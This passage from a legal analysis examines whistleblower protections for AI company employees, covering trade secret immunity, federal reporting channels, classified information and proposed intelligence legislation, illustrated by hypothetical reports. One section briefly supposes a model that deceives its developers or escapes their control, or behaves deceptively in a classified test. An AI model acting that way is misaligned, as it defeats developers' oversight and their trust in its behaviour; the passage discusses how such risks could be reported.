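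Menell proposed letting employees give trade secrets to people who already have a duty to protect them. The federal government holds its employees strictly accountable for leaking trade secrets, and lawyers must keep their clients' confidences. Investigators can therefore see the evidence while the company keeps its legitimate secrets from competitors.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy sponsored the amendment that added the immunity to the DTSA, and the Senate Judiciary Committee supported it unanimously in January 2016. Grassley is also the lead sponsor of the federal AI bill, which contains no comparable immunity.

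### How courts have applied it

The first reported decision went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, a large insurance company. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims practices. Later that week he carried boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer and refused to hand them back. Unum sued him for taking its property and trade secrets.

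In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's suit against Loftus. Orrick's *DTSA Immunity* gives three reasons: Loftus had not sued Unum, he had not made clear what illegal conduct he was reporting, and the facts about his giving the documents to his lawyer were uncertain. The court ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand over the documents to the court and destroy their copies. It also barred Loftus from giving the documents to any third party, presumably including the government, without the court's permission.

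In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell criticized the ruling and argued that immunity should end a case before the cost of defending it becomes a punishment. In his view, once an employee swears that they gave the documents only to a lawyer or official to report a violation, the company should have to produce evidence to the contrary. The statute partly supports him because it uses the word "immunity" several times, but it says only that the individual cannot be held liable, which does not expressly bar a lawsuit.

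Courts regularly treat the immunity as a defense that the employee must establish, according to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024). Steinmeyer (2026), in *Trade Secret Claims in Employment Litigation*, likewise tells lawyers that a defendant must plead it. Judges also look at how much the employee took. In *Thermo Fisher Scientific v. Arthur* (2023), a federal court in Missouri refused to dismiss a suit against a worker who had kept thousands of documents, arguably only a fraction of which related to the company's alleged violations.

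Employees who have already sued can claim immunity more easily. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) makes this point about *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), in which the employee had disclosed the documents at issue under a court's discovery order.

The clearest victory for a whistleblower came in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided in 2021. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Clearsulting dismissed Pircio that month. The two companies alleged that he then downloaded 57 confidential files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to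 the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Judge J. Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims. The companies said Pircio might have had other motives, but Calabrese held that impure motives did not matter when nobody alleged that Pircio had shared the files more widely than the statute allows. The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not improperly acquiring it. Calabrese replied that it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for giving documents to a lawyer but not for obtaining them.

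Pircio had an unusual advantage, because the companies had attached to their own complaint a letter from his lawyer saying that only the lawyer and government officials had received the files. Without that letter, the judge might have let the case continue, as in *Unum*. Other federal trial courts are free to disagree with Calabrese about how far the immunity covers taking documents.

An August 2025 ruling shows why it matters who receives a disclosure. Joshua Callington inspected factories and other suppliers for UL, an auditing company, and was a named source for a *New York Times* article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labor. UL said he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself and given some to the newspaper. In *UL v. Callington*, a federal judge in Illinois held that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for giving confidential files to the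 press, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). The decision concerned public policy and confidentiality agreements rather than section 1833(b), but that section's immunity would not cover a disclosure to a newspaper either.

### Secrets and dangers outside the immunity

The test outputs in Report A may be the company's trade secrets as well as Restricted Data. If the employee sends them in confidence to California's Attorney General to report a suspected violation, the immunity should defeat a trade secret claim by the company. It would not prevent a prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act, the Espionage Act or the export statutes, because these are not trade secret laws.

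Congress made this limit explicit in paragraph (b)(5). Unless section 1833(b) expressly provides otherwise, it does not authorize "an act that is otherwise prohibited by law" or limit liability for one. In *Pircio*, Calabrese said that the immunity therefore did not block a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. He dismissed that claim anyway, because Pircio had misused access he already had rather than hacking into anything.

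The required notice could mislead an employee about this limit. An AI company's contract may correctly state that the employee can give a trade secret to a lawyer or an official, but the statute does not require the contract to add that giving them the same file could be a federal crime if the file is classified. Relying on the notice might strengthen the employee's argument that they did not act willfully, but it would not give them immunity.

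The immunity also covers only suspected violations of law, and many dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve one. The employee in Report C can point to a violation, since stealing model weights is a crime even if concealing the theft is not. The employee in Report A may be able to as well, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, and the planned release might break it. But the chip flaw in Report B may not violate any law, however dangerous it is. A useful immunity for AI whistleblowers would have to cover serious dangers as well as violations.

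### Protection from prosecution

Laws against retaliation do not bind prosecutors, so an employee may stay silent for fear of prosecution even if the employer would not dare to fire them.

The case of Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, illustrates the risk. Drake took concerns about waste and surveillance to congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping documents. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. An immunity modeled on the DTSA would not have covered what he told the reporter. But according to his lawyers, some of the documents in the case were connected with his complaint to the inspector general, and a whistleblower might keep papers of that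 kind to support a report.

Drake's case also suggests that immunity for disclosure alone would be too narrow. The Espionage Act separately punishes unauthorized retention, so an employee could have immunity for handing over a file but face charges for having kept it. Calabrese avoided a similar gap in *Pircio* by interpreting trade secret law generously. Courts might be less generous with national security law, so Congress would need to extend immunity to the whole process of making a report.

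Congress has already accepted that a confidential report can be immune even when the underlying offense is serious. The DTSA immunity applies to economic espionage, a trade secret crime that carries up to 15 years in prison, and has no exception for secrets of military value. A spy gains little from the immunity because it covers disclosures to an American official or attorney, not to a foreign government.

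Menell's complaint about unpredictable rules also applies to secrecy and export law. Before sending a file, an employee may need to know whether it is classified, whether it contains unmarked Restricted Data, which export list covers it, which citizenships each recipient has held and where the email provider keeps its servers. The employee may not be able to get a lawyer's advice without showing the lawyer the file. A short list of permitted recipients would be much easier to follow in an emergency.

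Skeptics can reply that prosecutors seldom charge people who disclose secrets only to American officials. Most Espionage Act cases over leaks involve disclosures to journalists or foreign governments. Prosecutors can also agree not to bring charges, and in March 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco started a program to offer such agreements to people who voluntarily report crimes, according to WilmerHale. To qualify, a whistleblower must substantially help an investigation and disclose every crime they took part in.

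Prosecutors' restraint probably makes the legal risk smaller than many employees fear. But an employee cannot count on that restraint, and a negotiated promise not to prosecute normally comes after the employee has admitted what they did. The San Francisco program also covers only reports of crimes, so it doesn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. A statute could specify in advance which disclosures are safe.

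That certainty would depend on the procedure. If courts treated the new immunity as they treated Loftus's, the employee might have to prove it at trial, after an arrest and months of legal bills. Congress could instead require a hearing before trial, as Florida does for people who claim self-defense. In Florida, once the defendant makes an initial case for immunity, prosecutors must disprove it by clear and convincing evidence. A hearing about state secrets would be harder to run, although federal judges already have procedures for handling classified evidence in criminal cases.

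### Objections to a wider immunity

A trade secret belongs to a company, and there is little reason to let a company use its property to conceal a violation of the law. A nuclear weapon design, however, is kept secret to protect the public. If an employee discloses it, the disclosure may harm the public rather than the employer that did something wrong, so supporters of immunity cannot assume that what works for trade secrets will work for all secrets.

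Supporters of immunity can reply that the public also has an interest in hearing about the danger. Sending a file to a responsible official does not take it away from the public as a leak to a foreign government does. The harder question is who decides which officials are responsible. In the 1990s the Justice Department argued that Congress could not give employees a right to share classified information with Congress without executive branch approval. Immunity from prosecution is easier to defend than such a right, because Congress writes the criminal laws and can narrow them. Congress also created the category of Restricted Data, so its power to change the penalties for disclosing that data is especially clear.

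The harm from a mistake can also be permanent. When an employee wrongly takes a trade secret, a court can award damages and order its return, as the judge in *Unum* ordered Loftus to return the documents. But nobody can recall a weapon design that a foreign government has copied. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

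In Report A, staying silent could also do irreversible harm. If the company releases the model, many strangers may be able to get from it the same weapon design that the employee showed to a few state lawyers. This is a good argument when the employee is right about the danger, but a reasonable-belief rule would also protect employees who are wrong, and some of them would have spread a secret for no benefit. The argument also supports sending the warning more than it supports attaching the test outputs, since the Attorney General could start asking questions without them.

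Menell's proposal depends on trusted intermediaries, and ordinary lawyers and state officials are poor intermediaries for government secrets. A scrupulous lawyer may still keep the file on an office network that a foreign intelligence service can enter. In 2025 two prominent Washington law firms, Wiley Rein and Williams & Connolly, disclosed that hackers had broken into lawyers' email accounts, and investigators suspected a link to China. The DTSA protects disclosures to local officials as well as federal ones, but a local official may have nowhere secure to store a classified document.

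Requiring lawyers to have clearances would reduce this danger but make legal advice harder to get. Even a lawyer with a clearance needs the government's permission to see a particular secret. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a former Los Alamos employee wanted to show his lawyer a manuscript about China's nuclear weapons program, but the government considered parts of the manuscript classified. A federal appeals court said the trial judge should first try to decide, without the lawyer's help, whether the material was properly classified. An employee with an urgent warning cannot wait for such a dispute to end.

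Immunity on the DTSA model requires an actual disclosure to a permitted recipient, and the defendant must show that the disclosure qualifies. These requirements reduce the risk, which would worry some opponents, that a spy caught copying files could claim immunity by saying that they meant to give them to the FBI. Immunity for a copy given to the FBI would also not extend to a copy given to a foreign government. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court similarly protected the disclosure of medical trade secrets to the Justice Department but not their alleged use to compete with their owner, as Calabrese recounts in *Pircio*.

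The danger is greater if the immunity also covers gathering and keeping files, because a spy could collect documents for months under the pretense of preparing a report. Congress could require the employee to report promptly and take only the files needed for the report. But Menell objected to making whistleblowers prove that each document was relevant, because people without legal training cannot easily judge this. His objection is persuasive for trade secrets, but taking too many files on weapon designs is so dangerous that the employee should probably bear some of the risk of misjudging what is relevant.

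### Export controls compared with Restricted Data

The DTSA model is safer for export-controlled technology than for Restricted Data because most of the lawyers and officials on the DTSA's list can already lawfully receive export-controlled technology and keep it in an ordinary office.

For the same reason, copying the DTSA immunity into export law would change less than it first appears to. It would matter mainly if a lawyer turned out to be a foreign national, a foreign paralegal opened the file, or the email provider stored it abroad. Removing the civil penalty for such accidents would make it easier to seek advice, at little risk to national security in most cases.

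This immunity would not help the engineer in Report B, because the DTSA lists officials and attorneys, and the engineer sent the designs to a manager. Congress could add supervisors to the list, but that would abandon much of Menell's reasoning. The manager has a duty to keep the company's secrets from competitors, but the export license exists to control what reaches the manager's country. A general immunity for sending technology to foreign supervisors would also invite people to disguise illegal exports as safety reports. It would be better to leave the engineer responsible for attaching the designs, since a description of the flaw would usually have been enough.

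Congress would also need to decide whether the company remains liable. The DTSA protects only individuals, so if Congress copied it without changes, the Commerce Department could still fine an employer for an immune employee's export. The company would then have a reason to discourage such reports. The case for immunity is weaker for the most sensitive military data under the ITAR, where even one accidental release can do serious damage.

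Immunity would make a bigger legal difference for Restricted Data, which ordinary lawyers and state officials are not allowed to receive. The employee in Report A could send the outputs to the Attorney General's office without fear of prosecution. But immunity would not make the office any better able to protect them, and the federal government could not be sure how many copies existed.

Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the immunity to cleared recipients with a need to know. Disclosure to them is generally lawful already, so the immunity would mainly help employees who make an honest mistake about a recipient's clearance or need to know.

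## The case for reporting only to cleared recipients

Congress could keep the disclosure bans as they are and protect only employees who take secrets to someone allowed to receive them. Such a report breaks no secrecy law, so the employee needs no immunity. Judges would not have to decide whether an illegal report can be a "lawful act", and California's ban on retaliation would no longer protect a breach of federal law. Officials would learn of the danger, and the secret would stay with people who have a clearance, a need to know and a safe place to keep it.

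Cleared officials can also do more with the evidence. In Report A, the Energy Department's weapons specialists could tell whether the model had described a working weapon or a plausible mistake, but the staff of California's Attorney General could not. The federal government could then ask a court to stop the model's release under 42 U.S.C. 2280, the same statute it could use to stop California from circulating the file. The federal government would have to persuade a judge that releasing the model amounts to communicating Restricted Data, which would be a new argument, but California could not make that argument.

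Congress has built several channels of this kind. It wrote them for federal employees and contractors, so they fit AI companies badly.

### The path to the intelligence committees

The oldest channel, for federal employees, began with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which left out the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The general protection in the current law, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), which was at issue in the air marshal's case, excludes much secret information. But subparagraph (B) protects reports to the Special Counsel, who investigates reprisals, or to an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, even if the information is classified. Subparagraph (C) protects classified reports to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. AI company staff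 cannot use this channel, even if they work full-time on a federal contract, because they are not federal employees.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 does include contractors' employees. Its main provisions are now in 5 U.S.C. 416, and the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* sets out these steps:

1. The employee sends a written complaint to an inspector general. An employee of any contractor to the intelligence community can use the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who oversees all 18 agencies' joint work.
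2. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first give the agency head a statement of the complaint, through the inspector general, and then get and follow the agency head's directions on security.

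The employee may tell the committees that they filed a complaint, and when, without waiting for these steps. No court can review how the inspector general or the agency head handles the complaint.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which usually means a serious problem with "the funding, administration, or operations of an intelligence activity". A company's plan to sell a dangerous model is not an intelligence activity. The law is about the work of American agencies, which weakens any argument the employee in Report C could make that the theft of the weights qualifies because spies carried it out. The complaint would fit better if an American intelligence agency were running the stolen model on its own systems, or had learned of the theft and done nothing.

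### A route for people without clearances

Subsection (i) of section 416, which Congress added in December 2024, may matter more to AI companies than the rest of the act. It lets "an individual" disclose classified information to the inspector general of an intelligence agency, if the individual follows the applicable security procedures. The law treats the disclosure as authorized even if the individual had no clearance or authority to see the information, so the disclosure does not violate any nondisclosure agreement, secrecy regulation or "other provision of law" on unauthorized disclosure of national security information.

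This comes close to the immunity that the trade secret law offers, though it covers far fewer recipients. It also seems to cover Restricted Data, because the clause refers to the Atomic Energy Act's rules on controlling information.

The employee in Report A could use this clause if "an individual" means anyone. The rest of section 416 mostly gives rights to an "employee", so the different word suggests that Congress meant a wider group. But subsection (h) uses "individual" for someone who has already filed a complaint under the section, which only employees of agencies and contractors can do. The wider reading still seems better, because a clause for people with no authority to see a secret makes most sense if it also covers people who don't work with secrets.

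The clause does not excuse the employee for storing, removing or keeping the file improperly, so a copy of the outputs on a home laptop could still lead to charges. Ordinary email would not satisfy the security procedures, so the employee should call the inspector general's office, describe the problem without the secret details and ask how to hand over the file. The clause doesn't require the inspector general to act on the disclosure, and it doesn't ban retaliation.

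SB 53 may supply that ban. It protects a covered employee's report to "a federal authority", which seems clearly to include an inspector general. If both readings are right, the employee in Report A can already deliver the test outputs lawfully and keep the job.

### The contractor laws

Three other laws protect the jobs of federal contractors' employees. One of them, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. 3234), applies to companies that work for agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). It protects "lawful" disclosures about violations of federal law and about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That danger need not involve intelligence work, so a safety researcher at a company that sells a model to the NSA could report a danger in a different, commercial model.

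The permitted recipients include the Director of National Intelligence, the appropriate inspectors general, the intelligence committees and their members, and company supervisors. An employer cannot excuse a reprisal by showing that an agency official asked for it, unless the official had authority to give the order and the company had no choice. But the statute leaves enforcement to the President, so an employee who loses has no clear way to get a jury trial.

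Employees of defense contractors have stronger remedies under 10 U.S.C. 4701, and employees of most civilian contractors have them under 41 U.S.C. 4712. They complain to an inspector general and can sue and have a jury trial if the agency denies relief or takes more than 210 days. The statutes protect reports of dangers to public health or safety as well as misconduct on the contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so thousands of AI workers may have had this protection without knowing it.

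These two laws offer employees the best remedy in court, but they work poorly for secrets because they give the least guidance on where to report them. Employees may go to recipients including Members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's auditor), law enforcement officials and company managers who investigate misconduct, but the laws do not require the recipient to have a clearance or explain how to find one who does. The procurement rules state that the laws create no new right to disclose classified information. The laws also exclude disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency's activities, or that involve information an intelligence contractor's employee discovered while working for the agency.

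### The Energy Department's list of recipients

A program for workers in the nuclear weapons complex is the channel closest to what AI whistleblowers need. Congress created it in 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories. The program was codified for most of its history at 50 U.S.C. 2702. In December 2025, Congress repealed that section and enacted the same program as 10 U.S.C. 6242, according to a U.S. Code note.

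The program covers employees of the Energy Department and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department". The worker may disclose "classified or other information", which is broad enough for Restricted Data, to any of these recipients, listed in the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*:

- a member of the congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the agency that the information concerns;
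- a staff member of that committee who has the right clearance;
- the Energy Department's inspector general;
- the FBI;
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy has designated to receive that type of information.

The list excludes supervisors, state officials and private lawyers. Its separate entry for staff settles a question the federal AI bill leaves open. If the program applied to Report C, the employee could give the document to a committee aide with the right clearance, but not to the uncleared aide who received it.

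A worker must get guidance from the department's inspector general before making a disclosure. The inspector general identifies the possible recipients, explains how to protect the information, takes steps to protect the worker's identity and coordinates with any other agency the secret came from. This helps someone who has never handled a secret document more than a statute that only lists recipients would. It also gives one office control over the start of every report.

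The program covers fewer subjects than AI whistleblowers would want. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is "direct and specific evidence" of a violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress. A danger to the public is not enough, so the employee in Report A would have to rely on the possible violation of SB 53. SB 53 is a state law, which may count because the program covers violations of "law or Federal regulation".

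A worker who suffers a reprisal complains to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. Its director investigates any complaint that is not frivolous, and the Secretary must order the contractor to correct a proven reprisal. If the contractor refuses, the Secretary may sue, and the court can award damages. The program gives the worker no right to sue and sets no deadline for the investigation.

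Few AI workers qualify. The most likely to qualify are those who test models for nuclear knowledge with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA to develop a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. But a company that helps the government without a contract may not be a "contractor", and a colleague who works only on the commercial product is not engaged in defense activities.

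| Channel | What it protects | AI employee at a company with no federal contract | AI employee at a federal contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees' law, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | Job | No | No |
| Path to the intelligence committees, 5 U.S.C. 416(b) to (h) | Access to Congress | No | Only with an intelligence contract and a problem in an intelligence activity |
| Disclosure to an intelligence inspector general, 5 U.S.C. 416(i) | The disclosure itself | Probably | Probably |
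| Intelligence contractors, 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Job | No | Only with a contract for a covered intelligence agency |
| Other contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701 and 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Job | No | Yes, but with no right to disclose classified information |
| Energy Department program, 10 U.S.C. 6242 | Job | No | Only with an Energy Department contract and work on its defense activities |

An employee at a company with no federal contract will rarely hold a classified document, but a model could produce Restricted Data even at a company that has never dealt with the government. An employee there could rely on section 416(i) and whatever state law provides.

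### How the channels have worked

The best-known test of the process for reporting to the congressional intelligence committees began on August 12, 2019, when an intelligence officer filed a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found that the complaint was credible and raised an urgent concern, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, two weeks later. Maguire had seven days to forward it to the committees, but instead he consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint did not raise an urgent concern because the President's call was not an intelligence activity.

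Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but they did not receive it until September 25, more than six weeks after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump removed Atkinson the following April.

Supporters of the channel can point out that Congress got the complaint and the officer did not have to leak it, though Congress got it largely because its members knew about it and demanded it. In a history of the provisions, the Congressional Research Service (2021) listed open questions, including whether a complaint can concern someone outside the intelligence agencies and whether the law does enough to stop officials from revealing a whistleblower's name. The service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* describes later changes, including a 2022 law that gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what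 is an urgent concern. A future official in Maguire's position therefore could not rely on the Justice Department's contrary view.

Complaints could still be delayed after that change. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on one that an intelligence official had filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Members of Congress had waited about nine months to see it. The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of withholding the security directions needed to deliver it. Her office denied wrongdoing, and the inspector general's office had not found the allegations against her credible. Under the statute, an employee whose complaint is not found credible may approach the committees directly, but still needs directions from the agency head.

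Complaining to an inspector general did not keep Thomas Drake and the people he helped from becoming suspects in a leak investigation. In 2002, several of Drake's former colleagues and a congressional aide complained, with his help, to the Pentagon's inspector general about the NSA's spending on a surveillance program. The inspector general's report supported much of their criticism. In 2007, FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper story searched the homes of Drake and the people who had complained. Prosecutors charged only Drake, who had also spoken to a reporter, so his indictment is not clear evidence that the complaint led to prosecution.

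Broader counts are not encouraging either. In 2020 the GAO found that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations. Investigations took an average of 113 days at the fastest office and 410 at the slowest. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 reprisal claims at six agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. Many of the other claims may have been weak, but an employee choosing whether to speak up would reasonably find one success in 190 discouraging.

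Some workers may not know that the channels exist. In August 2026, Wagner reported in *Watchdog* that an inspector general had found that the NSA's nondisclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law. The agency routinely failed to tell its staff about their rights. The Trump administration was then considering a standard agreement for employees across the government.

### Capture and delay

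An agency that wants to use a model may not want to hear that the model is dangerous, and the agency may have approved the secrecy that hides the evidence. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent, but the President can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued. Every report under the weapons program needs guidance from the Energy Department's inspector general, so a weak or vacant office could stall them all.

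The usual reply is that employees should be able to report to several recipients who do not answer to one another. The Energy program provides this by listing Congress and the FBI as well as the inspector general. The arrangement would be stronger if workers could get their security guidance from any of the three.

Delay is harder to fix because handling secrets carefully takes time. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a complaint can take 21 days to reach the intelligence committees, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. An employee can avoid some of the delay by splitting the report. In Report A, the employee could immediately send California's Attorney General a warning with no secret details, and send the test outputs to a federal inspector general by a slower route.

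### Losing a clearance

A worker who uses a channel correctly can still lose access to secrets, and therefore their job. In 1995, Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told a member of the House intelligence committee about a paid CIA informant's links to killings in Guatemala. The CIA later took away his access to its most sensitive information. A Justice Department opinion written for the panel deciding on his clearance discussed the executive branch's rules on giving classified information to members of Congress, but left the clearance decision to the panel.

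Courts offer little help because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which judges have applied even to claims of retaliation for protected speech. The Energy Department revoked the clearance of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist at one of its contractor-run laboratories, after he publicly criticized the FBI and American foreign policy, and he lost his job. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed his retaliation claim. The judges said they could not decide it without examining the department's reasons for revoking the clearance, which *Egan* did not allow.

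Congress responded by forbidding agencies to use clearances for reprisal. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains that an inspector general must investigate when an employee alleges such reprisal. An employee who exhausts the agency's own process can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel only makes recommendations, and the agency head makes the final decision.

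The federal appeals court in Washington recognized a narrow exception to *Egan* in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012). It held that an FBI employee could sue over a colleague's retaliatory report to security officials if the colleague knew the report was false. That exception would help an AI engineer whose manager invented a security violation, but not one whose manager reported a real but trivial mistake.

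This threat matters less in AI than in the intelligence agencies. The senders of Reports A and B have no clearance to lose, and the company could move the sender of Report C to commercial work. The threat is more serious for employees who work only on classified projects.

### Who can judge a frontier AI danger

An inspector general's staff are mostly auditors, lawyers and investigators. They can establish that a manager ignored a test result, but they would need help interpreting the result.

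The NNSA and the weapons laboratories can help with nuclear dangers. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center works to protect AI systems from foreign spies and hackers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models with developers' consent. Since 2024 it has also run a group on national security testing with other agencies, including the Energy Department and its laboratories. None of these offices appears by name on the lists of recipients, though the Secretary of Energy could designate one for the weapons program.

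Responsibility for AI across the intelligence agencies is less clear. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the Biden administration had a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, but no statute created the position, and in July 2026 it was uncertain whether anyone still held it.

The shortage of experts is only a partial objection to cleared channels. Information about weapons and foreign spies is secret partly because the government has people who work on those subjects, and they are the right people to assess Reports A and C. Judging whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control takes different knowledge, which is found mostly in the companies. But evidence of such risks is seldom classified, so most employees who have it can report it without a cleared channel.

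A harder case is a classified test in which a model behaves deceptively. Assessing it requires someone who understands both the model and the secret project. An outside researcher could do this with a temporary clearance. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) favors faster clearances, or one-time access to particular secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers. The committee's purpose is to counter foreign threats, but the same arrangement could also be used to review whistleblowers' claims. It is hard to know how quickly this could happen, because the committee shares the GAO's concern that the government's data on how long clearances take are unreliable.

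### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would change the last step in reporting to the intelligence committees. Section 306 would let an employee contact the committees without security directions if the Director does not provide them within seven days. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the section differently, as requiring inspectors general to give guidance within seven days. The bill's wording is more useful to a whistleblower because the Director could no longer block a report by not responding.

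The section amends the laws for complaints through the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and the CIA's inspector general. It does not amend section 416, which has the same requirement for complaints that NSA contractors take to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the bill passes, an AI employee on an NSA contract should use the intelligence community's inspector general rather than the Pentagon's. The bill does not suspend the secrecy laws, so an employee without directions would still need to find a secure way to deliver the file.

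Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment to add whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier years, some for five years in a row. The committee rejected it 9 to 8, with every Republican voting against it. Wyden welcomed section 306, but objected that whistleblowers must still give the details of their complaints to the directors they may be complaining about.

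The House bill, H.R. 9624, would instead give the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community law enforcement powers and create a permanent chief AI officer, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which approved it on July 20. Federal News Network reports that the current inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports the new powers and argued in a statement to Congress that an office with them could have protected whistleblowers in earlier intelligence scandals. The powers might help Fox's office preserve evidence at an agency, but they would not speed up a complaint or expand who can receive one.

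Both bills would also bring AI companies closer to the intelligence agencies. The House bill would expand the NSA's AI center, and the Senate bill would have the center share threat intelligence with frontier developers in a three-year pilot program. The center would have to offer outside researchers a place to test models before release. More AI employees would see classified information, and more of them might work for an intelligence contractor and gain the protection of section 3234. Employees who receive a classified briefing at a company without such a contract would not gain that protection. The Senate's pilot could include such companies, since it is not limited to developers that sell to intelligence agencies.

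## Whether an employer may fire the whistleblower for the breach

A company that fires the sender of Report A, B or C will probably say that the employee mishandled protected information and that it would have fired anyone who did the same, rather than that it objected to the warning. The outcome of a real case would probably depend on whether a judge or jury believes that explanation.

### What each side must prove

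SB 53 and the federal bill share a two-stage burden of proof. At the first stage, the employee must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the firing, but it need not be the main one. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove retaliatory intent. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same burdens of proof, taken from airline law, as the federal bill. A firing may therefore count as retaliation even if the manager bore the whistleblower no grudge.

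The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. In California courts, that means showing that this is "highly probable". The Court in *Murray* explained the test as whether the employer would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had not made the report. An employer that had a good reason to fire the employee must still show that it would have acted on that reason.

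Under SB 53, in FindLaw's text, the developer must show that the firing would have happened for "legitimate, independent reasons". California's older whistleblower law uses the same phrase, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that the two-stage test governs claims under that law. The airline law lacks the word "independent", which helps the employee because a reason that exists only because of the report is hard to call independent.

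The same dispute can arise long before trial. Section 1107.1 requires judges to grant appropriate temporary relief, which could include reinstatement, once there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. But temporary relief cannot stop a developer from disciplining an employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company in Report A would have trouble calling the breach unrelated, because the breach is the email on which the employee's suit is based.

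### When the report is the breach

Suppose the employee in Report A forwards the test outputs to California's Attorney General without a covering letter, so the outputs are both the warning and the Restricted Data. The employee easily passes the first stage, since the company admits that it fired them for sending the outputs.

At the second stage, the two sides disagree about which hypothetical to consider. The employee argues that without the report, the outputs would have stayed inside the company, which would have had no reason to fire anyone. The company argues that it would also have fired an employee who sent the same outputs to the same office for an unprotected reason, such as showing off their work in a job application.

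SB 53's wording favors the employee's version of the comparison. The test is what would have happened if the employee "had not engaged in activities protected by this section", and the protected activity is disclosing information to the Attorney General. The company's version would also let employers defeat many claims by calling the report a breach of confidentiality. But under the employee's version, employees are better protected the more completely they merge a secret with a warning. A judge who disliked that result might accept the company's version, or hold that federal law preempts this part of the claim.

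Under the federal bill, the burdens of proof would matter less in such a case, because the outcome would depend mostly on whether sending the outputs was a "lawful act". If it was not, the employee has no protected report and loses at the first stage, but if it was, the company has almost no argument left at the second stage.

### When they can be separated

The engineer's email in Report B contains a message describing the flaw and an attachment with the chip designs. The engineer could have sent one without the other. A court can therefore protect the message and still allow the company to punish the engineer for sending the attachment.

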